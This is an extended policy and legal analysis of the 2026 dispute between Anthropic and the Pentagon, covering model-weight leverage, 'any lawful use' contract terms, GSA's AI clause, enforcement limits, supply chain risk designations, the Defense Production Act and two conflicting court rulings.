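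The earlier made-up example shows how the leverage changes over time. Supplier A's model is worth 100 to the state and B's is worth 90, while switching costs 60. Suppose each supplier's newest model improves by 5 a month, and A refuses to supply new versions but can't switch off the old one. At first the state loses nothing. After six months it is missing 30 worth of improvements. After 14 months B's model is worth 160, or 100 after the cost of switching, so the state may as well switch, and its loss stops growing at 70, the same amount it would have lost immediately if A had been able to cut off the model on the first day.

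So when the state holds the weights, A eventually has just as much leverage, but has to wait for it. The delay is a serious weakness for a company that objects to something a government is doing now. Faster progress would shorten the wait. If both models improved by 10 a month, the loss would reach 70 after seven months.

The state can also limit this leverage by keeping B installed. With a switching cost of only 10, it moves to B after four months at the original pace, and its loss never exceeds 20. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks. The slow removal of Claude showed that an agreement isn't the same as a working replacement, but Anthropic's leverage from the next version was probably greatest before that date.

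Critics of supplier control want governments to secure further protections in advance. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* argues that the government needs the technical and contractual authority to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version or return to an earlier one, and that it should be able to continue essential operations if its relationship with the vendor fails. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) makes a similar case and adds that the state should be able to replace any supplier's model with another.

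Freezing and rollback are most useful when the supplier runs the model, because the supplier can then change the model's behaviour without the customer's agreement. Wei and Shu call this "version drift" and point out that even an improvement can change which requests a model refuses or what mistakes it makes. The Pentagon already had much of this protection on its closed networks, where Claude Gov stayed the same until the department approved a replacement. A contractual right to keep using the old version would still matter if the supplier ended the agreement. But a government that relies on freezing or rollback for long will fall further behind, because neither gives it a better model.

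Wei and Shu's design lets a state switch to another model, or continue with reduced capability, if a supplier withdraws. Commercial models only supply analysis. Software that the state owns assigns each task to a model, converts the answers into a common format, applies the rules on use and keeps the logs. A human must approve any important action.

Their argument is conceptual, and they didn't build or test the system. The removal of Claude offers some support for it, since by Michael's account the work on Palantir's platforms moved months before the rest. Software between the users and the model seems to make the model easier to change. But the software was Palantir's, so the Pentagon became less dependent on a developer while still depending on an integrator. A common format would also reduce performance if it prevented the state from using whatever each model does best.

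Wei and Shu want the state to control when a system refuses a request, which version it runs and what it logs. For a developer, this is the most important part of the design. Their system could have stricter human checks and better records for investigators than one built around a single supplier's model. But the developer would have no part in enforcing those checks and no right to see the records, so its own limits would apply only if the state adopted them.

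A government could go further and have the model updated. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can have modified and upgraded, but that its strategy for acquiring the necessary intellectual property rights is conflicted. With those rights and the weights, a contractor could train an old model on new material to keep it useful for longer, and might also train away some of the developer's restrictions. The contractor would find it much harder to make the old model match the developer's next one, which may come from a new training run that uses far more computing power and includes data the developer has never shared.

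## What usage terms in government contracts can enforce

Anthropic could not monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude or switch the model off, so its two restrictions on military use depended almost entirely on contract terms. Such a term has no effect until the government agrees to it, and after that it is useful only if someone can discover a breach and has a remedy worth pursuing.

### From the seller's licence to "any lawful use"

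American agencies have usually bought commercial software on the seller's terms. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, has long required them to accept the licence a company customarily gives the public if it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The administration has been rewriting the rulebook, and the General Services Administration (GSA) has used new text for the part on commercial purchases since 3 November 2025. The practice seems to have continued, however. In *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (March 2026), the law firm Wiley wrote that GSA's Schedules, its long-term contracts open to all agencies, typically include vendors' standard licence terms.

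This default favours sellers less than it appears to, because standard federal contracts for commercial products rank their documents in case of conflict. The description of what the government is buying comes first, followed by several mandatory clauses and then the software licence. Any higher-ranked term that conflicts with a usage policy in the licence therefore overrides it. Without such a term, the usage policy stands.

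On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". His six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), gave the department's head of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one specific to AI. The Pentagon had already made this demand of Anthropic, and Hegseth's order extended it to every supplier.

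The memorandum binds only officials, so a supplier can still decline to sign. It mainly left the Pentagon's negotiators less room to compromise. Hegseth also weakened suppliers' bargaining position by telling programme managers to insist on modular systems that other companies can work on without the main contractor's help, and by making delivery of new models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases.

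Negotiators found some room all the same, since OpenAI obtained restrictions that go beyond a bare "any lawful use" clause.

### The terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's wording was the simplest. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company's policy for Pentagon work always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Both prohibitions apply even when the use is legal. The Pentagon objected to this because it wanted the right to "all lawful uses" for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits. The public record leaves parts of the prohibitions unclear, such as how many people an agency has to watch before the surveillance counts as "mass".

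OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February and published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026). The company lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The extracts are weaker than the list. They allow "all lawful purposes" and bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban doesn't cover a weapon if no rule requires human control of it. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and for rigorous testing, but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI relies largely on technical safeguards to close this gap.

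The original surveillance term prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied that prohibition to existing legal authorities. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that it left "legitimate questions unanswered" about how AI could enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies.

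On its face, the amendment forbids something the law allows, since agencies can legally buy such data. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's memorandum, and it suggests the Pentagon would accept a limit on lawful use from a supplier it wanted to keep. But because OpenAI's term uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", accidental over-collection, which Amodei had warned about, would not breach it.

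Two of OpenAI's other assurances are harder to check. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services. The published contract language omits this promise, so outsiders can't tell whether it is binding. OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes could not loosen the limits. The published extracts support this for Directive 3000.09, which they cite by its date of 25 January 2023, but they give no date for "applicable law" or for the "Department policy" that determines when a weapon needs human control. Unless another part of the contract freezes these, the Pentagon could argue that they mean the law and policy in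 force on the day of use.

Outsiders know the terms of Google's agreement with the Pentagon only from the press, beginning with a report by The Information in April 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the newspaper. Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. The company says it remains committed to a "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions",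 according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any use the policy doesn't prohibit | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | Prohibits mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | States a limit that critics call non-binding |
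| Autonomous weapons | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibits independent direction where law or policy requires human control | States a limit, "without appropriate human oversight", that critics call non-binding |
| Public evidence | Court findings and company statements | Extracts chosen by the company | Press reports, partly confirmed by an official |

### GSA's clause for AI purchases

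GSA drafted its own clause for the AI it buys on behalf of other agencies. It published the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), on 6 March, a week after the President's order against Anthropic. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have prohibited refusals based on the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA placed the clause in the part of the contract that takes precedence over the rest, so it would have overridden any usage policy.

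GSA specified that the ban on refusals would not require any company to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could therefore keep a refusal it had trained into the model, but would have had to remove a filter that blocked the same request to enforce a usage policy. This would have given developers a reason to train the limits they cared about into the weights, where an agency finds them much harder to remove.

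Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a new draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compared the two drafts and found that the new one dropped both the "any lawful purpose" licence and the ban on policy-based refusals. The new licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), and it covered only commercially available features. If an agency bought a model to summarise benefit claims and then used it to look for protesters, the supplier could object that the second use was outside the contract, without having to prove that it was illegal. But this protection would depend on how narrowly the contract described the work, because a phrase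 like "analytical support" would cover nearly any use.

The June draft was stricter than the March draft in some respects. The March draft would have let the two sides agree to change the licence for a particular order, while the June draft required written authorisation for any change from the contracting officer, the official with authority to make and manage a contract. The June draft also required suppliers to "ensure" that their models followed a set of "unbiased AI principles", whereas the March draft required only commercial efforts to do so. Pullin and her colleagues warned that this change mattered for companies whose models have built-in content moderation. Even if an agency could no longer object to a model's refusal because it reflected company policy, it might still have objected that the refusal was biased.

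GSA issued a final clause at the end of September, effective 19 October. It used a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its own regulations for a whole category of contracts before it completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The final clause drops most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" and requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that the clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service.

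The reactions Will (2026) collected in *'Hallelujah'* were mostly about bias and data protection. The procurement lawyers and civil liberties groups she interviewed would probably have complained if the "any lawful purpose" licence had come back. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, considered the final wording much less harmful than earlier drafts, though he thought it left an official some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The government may also suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems.

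Civilian procurement has moved partway back towards the seller's terms, while the Pentagon has moved away from them. In late October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, offering agencies 40% off metered use of Claude (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The formal rulemaking is still to come and could change the clause again.

### Who decides, and who would find out

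Suppose a contract prohibits domestic surveillance, and a military office uses the model to search purchased phone-location data for people who attended protests near its base. The office's lawyers conclude that this counts as protecting the base, not as surveillance, though the developer would disagree if it knew.

If a developer submits a claim, the government's contracting officer decides it first, and that decision is final unless the developer appeals in time, according to Business Law Today. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the developer would have to show that the government had broken the law, which might depend on classified facts and legal opinions the developer has never seen. Even Google's agreement, which denies the company a veto only over "lawful" decisions, lets officials judge first what is lawful. A prohibition with its own standard, like Anthropic's, is easier to apply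 because a judge could examine what the government did with the data without deciding whether surveillance law permits it.

A developer that sold its model through an integrator may not be able to submit a claim to the agency, because it may have no contract with it. Pullin and her colleagues point out that some AI providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

A developer can enforce its terms only if somebody tells it about a breach. It can't read the prompts on a classified network, and the data-protection rules in GSA contracts limit what it can see. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which let a supplier's staff look at government data only to provide the service or respond to incidents, and made every access visible to the government. The June version kept limits on human access. The final clause adds a definition of "government usage context", meaning records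 that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. These records are worth protecting because a foreign intelligence service would want them, but a developer would also need them to prove a breach. The March draft required suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, but it didn't require agencies to report their own breaches of a supplier's usage policy.

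The developer would then have to learn of misuse through leaks, investigations or journalists. An official who described a classified misuse to an employee of the developer who lacked the right clearance could be committing a crime. The official could go to an inspector general or a congressional committee instead, but neither would have to inform the developer. In April, more than 600 Google employees wrote to their chief executive asking him to reject all classified work because otherwise "such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

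### Remedies, and the duty to keep working

If the developer did discover a breach and could prove it, it would mostly be suing for money. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the United States, can award damages but generally can't order an agency to stop using a product in a forbidden way. Damages compensate for financial loss, and a developer loses very little when an agency that has already paid for a model misuses it. Anthropic did win an injunction in March, but it was directed at the government's sanctions, not at any breach of the usage policy.

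Copyright law doesn't help much either, because owners can only recover money when the government copies their work without permission. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, the Navy had installed a German company's 3D graphics program on hundreds of thousands of computers without tracking its use as agreed. The company won its appeal in 2021, and the Court of Federal Claims then awarded it $154,400, a tiny fraction of what it had sought. If a developer had a 5% chance of discovering a misuse and could expect an award of that size, the expected cost to the government would be under $8,000.

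Termination is a more serious threat. OpenAI has said that if the government broke its terms, "as with any contract, we could terminate it". But unlike most commercial contracts, federal contracts can oblige a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. 41 U.S.C. 7103(g) lets agencies require this, and the standard disputes clause does so. The contractor must "proceed diligently" and comply with the contracting officer's decisions until the claim or appeal is over. Business Law Today notes that commercial contracts seldom contain anything similar. A clause that GSA adopted in 2018 for suppliers' licences went further. It barred a supplier that suspected a breach from revoking the government's rights, and required it to pursue its claim and keep performing.

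A supplier that stops anyway will itself be in breach if a court later finds that the government's breach wasn't serious enough to justify stopping. The government can also record the stoppage in its database of contractors' past performance, which officials consult when they award new contracts.

A company can leave without taking this risk by completing its contract and not seeking another, although this does not stop a use that is already happening. Google did this with Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System. The project used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on it. Google's managers refused, and according to Business Law Today they probably had no right to cancel. Google completed the contract and declined to seek another. In the next three years it won other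 defence and intelligence work, including part of a large CIA cloud contract.

Some AI agreements may avoid these rules. Prototype deals like the ones the Pentagon signed in 2025 are often "other transactions", which are exempt from most procurement regulations, so the two sides can write their own terms on disputes and termination. OpenAI may have negotiated a real right to leave, but the extracts it published contain no termination clause. By contrast, both of GSA's drafts made the government's licence irrevocable for as long as the work lasted, which would have made it very hard for a developer to respond to a breach by withdrawing permission to use the model.

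Usage terms still have some effect. Agencies employ lawyers who read contracts, and an official who doesn't want to carry out a forbidden task can point to the clause. An inspector general can audit against it. The Pentagon also behaved as if the terms mattered, since it would have had little reason to fight so hard over two prohibitions it could safely ignore. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it, which suggests he was objecting partly to the principle. But he may also have expected his own people to obey the contract.

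### Whether the law already sets the limits

The government replies that companies don't need to write limits because law and military policy already contain them. According to the Washington Examiner, Pentagon officials say they don't want to conduct mass domestic surveillance or use fully autonomous weapons, but they refuse to give a private company the final say. OpenAI believed after its negotiations that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. The Fourth Amendment restricts unreasonable searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act governs electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes, and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the military's role in law enforcement. These laws bind the government whichever model it uses, while a company's usage policy stops applying when the agency changes supplier. Breaking some of these laws is also a crime.

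The argument works well for clearly illegal conduct, where a company's prohibition adds little and barely restricts the government. The dispute is about conduct that is legal, or might be. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Its main example was bulk data analysis. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology explained the gap in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). Government agencies may lawfully buy commercially available data from brokers. Using AI to analyse enough of it can amount to mass surveillance of Americans, which he said current law doesn't prohibit.

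Until recently, the cost of labour prevented much of the surveillance that the law allowed. If an analyst needed an hour to turn one person's purchased records into a profile, profiling 340 million people would occupy 170,000 analysts for a year, and no agency would attempt it. If a model could do the same work for one cent a person, profiling the whole country would cost $3.4 million. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are anything like them, an agency could legally buy data and profile the whole country, which legislators had little reason to plan for when they wrote the surveillance statutes.

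Officials can fairly answer that Congress, not a software vendor, should fill such a gap. Until Congress does, a contract that allows "any lawful use" allows whatever the gap leaves legal. OpenAI's amendment on purchased data shows that a contract can cover the gap in the meantime, at least on paper. But Brown said people should not have to rely on trust in AI laboratories or intelligence agencies for their safety.

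The government's argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, because most of the relevant limits are the Pentagon's own policy. A secretary of defence can revise Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute. In his January memorandum, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding of AI and ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. He also told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his instructions. A contract that forbids only what department policy forbids could therefore become looser without being renegotiated, unless it specifies the policy as of a particular date.

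## How a government can punish or compel a developer that refuses

A developer that turns down the government's terms can expect to lose the contract. In February 2026 the Trump administration went further, trying to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and every business that works for the military, and threatening to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Two federal courts have since ruled on parts of this and reached opposite results.

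### From the first talks to the designations

When the Pentagon asked for an "any lawful use" clause in autumn 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael argued about these two restrictions by email from 4 December to 4 March and traded draft contract language. The district court found that the private negotiations stayed respectful.

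Both sides were blunter in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against democracies abusing AI, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Journalists quoted Pete Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the model being unsafe or compromised. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

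Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order that every agency stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against the company, with civil and criminal consequences, if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

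A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He called the decision final.

Michael completed a four-page memorandum with the supporting analysis on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, the same day that Michael emailed Amodei to say the two sides were very close to a deal. Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. It also had to file in the D.C. Circuit, because only that court can review an exclusion under the second statute.

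### Two supply chain statutes

10 U.S.C. 3252 applies only to the Pentagon. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and control, or weapons. The exclusion can cover components bought for such systems, but not equipment a contractor happens to acquire while doing other work.

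The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described these adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the department's under secretary for intelligence.

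41 U.S.C. 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets any agency head covered by the act bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. According to the D.C. Circuit, the agency head must make the same two findings about necessity and lesser measures, and must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first. The agency head can delay notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Yale's Notice & Comment blog describes the law as rarely used. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, points out that the supply chain risk label usually goes to companies that officials suspect of ties to hostile governments.

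For AI, an important difference between the definitions is that section 4713 covers risk from "any person", not only an adversary. The risk is that this person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or manipulate its use.

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to choose bombing targets and tells the Pentagon. It would be a stretch to call the company an adversary, or its open refusal subversion. But the company is legally a person, and it has shaped how its product works, so whether section 4713 applies depends on the word "manipulate". If the word implies bad intent, as "sabotage" and "maliciously" do, the section does not apply. If it means only to control or alter something, the section might cover nearly any deliberate limit in a model.

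### Orders without a statute

Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors went well beyond what either statute allowed. Read literally, it would have prevented an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer passengers' emails. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised a ban that broad, and argued that Hegseth therefore couldn't have meant it literally.

Judge Lin took his words at face value. The ban came from the head of the department and was worded to take effect immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce it without formal procedure by quietly not renewing the contracts of companies that ignored it. The government's lawyers had also declined to accept an injunction against the ban. Although nobody later defended the order, it remained in effect for 27 days before Lin suspended it in March. In that time, law firms warned contractors to reconsider their relationships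 with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts.

The President's order to civilian agencies had a similar problem. According to a Lawfare analysis, the order had no apparent statutory basis, and companies could challenge any contract terminations that relied on it. The established way to exclude a contractor from all federal work is suspension or debarment, which gives the contractor procedural protections that Anthropic did not receive.

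Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his powers, because the company had cited the relevant statutes only in passing and had not shown that he lacked constitutional authority. She relied on other grounds to stop the agencies from carrying out the order. A future president who gave such an order for a better reason, and let the company respond first, might therefore have a stronger case.

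### The Defense Production Act

Excluding a developer punishes it without giving the government the use it wanted. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, might let the government compel that use. It lets the President require a company to accept an order for national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. Wilful disobedience is a crime.

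These powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing them, and the government could not issue a new order during a lapse. A developer facing this threat would therefore first need to check whether the powers were still in force. In Anthropic's case, Hegseth never issued an order, so the courts did not have to decide whether the act would have allowed one.

The government could most easily have defended an order for the existing Claude Gov model without the two contractual restrictions, because this would have changed only the terms of sale, not the product. But the Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have said that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that the rule concerns matters like price and payment, not what a customer does with the goods.

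But Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy on the Pentagon's networks anyway, so such an order would mainly have protected the Pentagon and its contractors from a claim that they had broken the agreement.

An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would be harder to justify. The same Commerce rules generally let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could say that it has never sold a model without its safety training. The government's best answer would be that Anthropic already makes special versions, such as Claude Gov, and has helped make Claude usable for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This answer is fairly good for a small adjustment but much weaker for an order to remove the model's training in values, which would amount to designing a different product.

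Forcing a developer to build a new model would also be hard in practice. The government can check whether a factory has delivered 10,000 shells that meet a specification, but it would find it much harder to check whether reluctant researchers had done their best work, and some of them might resign instead.

### Essential and dangerous at once

At the same meeting, Hegseth threatened both to compel Anthropic and to exclude it. Lin thought the threats were inconsistent, because using the Defense Production Act would have implied the company was essential to national security, while the designation implied it was a danger.

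However, a government can depend on a supplier and still have good reason to replace it. A country that buys all its ammunition from an unfriendly neighbour might well do whatever it could to keep the deliveries coming until it found another source. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February partly fits this pattern, because he told Anthropic to go on serving the Pentagon while the department found a replacement.

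The defence works less well for the government's later claim that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. An official who believed this would hardly want to force the company to build that model. The safer course would have been to keep the version the Pentagon had already tested and buy the next one elsewhere. The threats make more sense as two ways of pressuring a company than as responses to a single security problem.

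### The California ruling

The district court ruled on 27 August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated section 3252.

For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from the government's own documents. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused it in his post of "a master class in arrogance".

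The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't accept this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern. The government had also told her that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. She took this to mean that Anthropic couldn't have avoided punishment by signing.

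The government has more freedom to respond to its contractors' speech than to the general public's, because it needs to run its operations efficiently. Lin held that this freedom covers decisions about contracts but not making a public example of a company. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test. At the hearing, its lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

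The due process ruling was based on the government barring Anthropic before the company had a chance to answer the security allegations, even though it already knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms. Lin thought a chance to respond might have made a real difference, because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistaken claim that it could interfere with a running model.

Michael had written that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto" and therefore met the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts and hacks, not open disagreement over a contract, and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking difficult questions or insisting on its terms.

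Hegseth had also skipped required steps. In his letters to Congress, he didn't discuss any less intrusive measures, not even the obvious one of accepting Amodei's repeated offers to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time and could hardly judge the other side neutrally.

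Thayer (2026) criticised the decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful uses. A commander could reasonably worry about this, but Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to end the contract, and the government did not show her why it also needed to keep Anthropic out of unrelated agencies.

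### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under section 4713. In an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, the court held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that further integration of Claude posed a risk that the statute covers.

The judges began their reasoning with how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, including avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Government users had already run into such refusals, and the judges thought the disagreement over an overseas operation then left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the majority considered it the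 secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology.

This argument is strongest when it concerns general principles, such as respect for political freedom. A company can tell a customer exactly which contract terms it wants, but it can't predict how a model trained on such principles will respond to every military request, even if it is open about the training.

The same is true of other frontier models, as the government had in effect conceded in California, and this weakens the majority's argument. The remaining difference was that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, but it isn't clear how accepting them would have reduced the risk from training, since a contract term doesn't change the model. The Pentagon could plausibly answer that a company willing to sign is less likely to train unwelcome limits into its next version, but its claim of risk would then rest on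 a prediction about the company's future attitude.

The court had to decide whether the statute requires evidence of hostility for an exclusion. The majority seems to have thought it does not, since Anthropic's main complaint about the ruling is that it gives officials power over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the decision when, it argues, Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less sure of their position.

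The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had given the company prompt notice of the exclusion and its reasons, and then a fair opportunity to contest it. The judges agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but they found no causal link between the advocacy and the harm.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this part of the opinion at length. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a contract in July 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. Even Amodei's January essay didn't end the talks. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas acknowledged the "pungent" language in Hegseth's post but read the post as mainly about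 that refusal.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, but summaries of her opinion conflict. According to Reason, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she didn't reach the First Amendment claim. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. This is probably an error, because she would then have agreed with the majority on the central question. It is also hard to reconcile with her remark at the hearing in May that the Pentagon's actions were "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

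### Where the courts agree and differ

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Section 3252 designation, orders to agencies, ban on contractors' dealings | Section 4713 exclusion |
| Can a refusal of terms support a finding of security risk? | No, without some basis to suspect covert sabotage | Yes, together with doubts about whether the model will perform as needed |
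| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the sanctions | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

The different wording of the two statutes explains some of this. A judge could hold, without contradiction, that Anthropic is not an "adversary" under section 3252 but is a "person" who might manipulate a product under section 4713. The courts also reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit didn't have to justify the ban on contractors' commercial dealings, which was the hardest measure to connect to any security risk.

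The two courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because both courts looked at the same few weeks. Katsas's timeline shows that advocacy alone had not provoked the Pentagon before. But Anthropic's two restrictions were also old, and they hadn't provoked it either. In late February, Anthropic rejected a direct demand for the first time, and did so publicly. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal of terms and political speech, so the order of events can't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to the refusal or the speech.

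The meeting on 24 February is better evidence. Hegseth threatened the designation and the wider exclusion there, two days before Amodei's statement, and made both depend on the contract term. This suggests that a silent refusal would also have brought heavy sanctions, which supports the D.C. Circuit. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Michael's memorandum lists the company's publicity among the reasons its risk level rose. Most likely, the refusal caused the break and the publicity made the response harsher.

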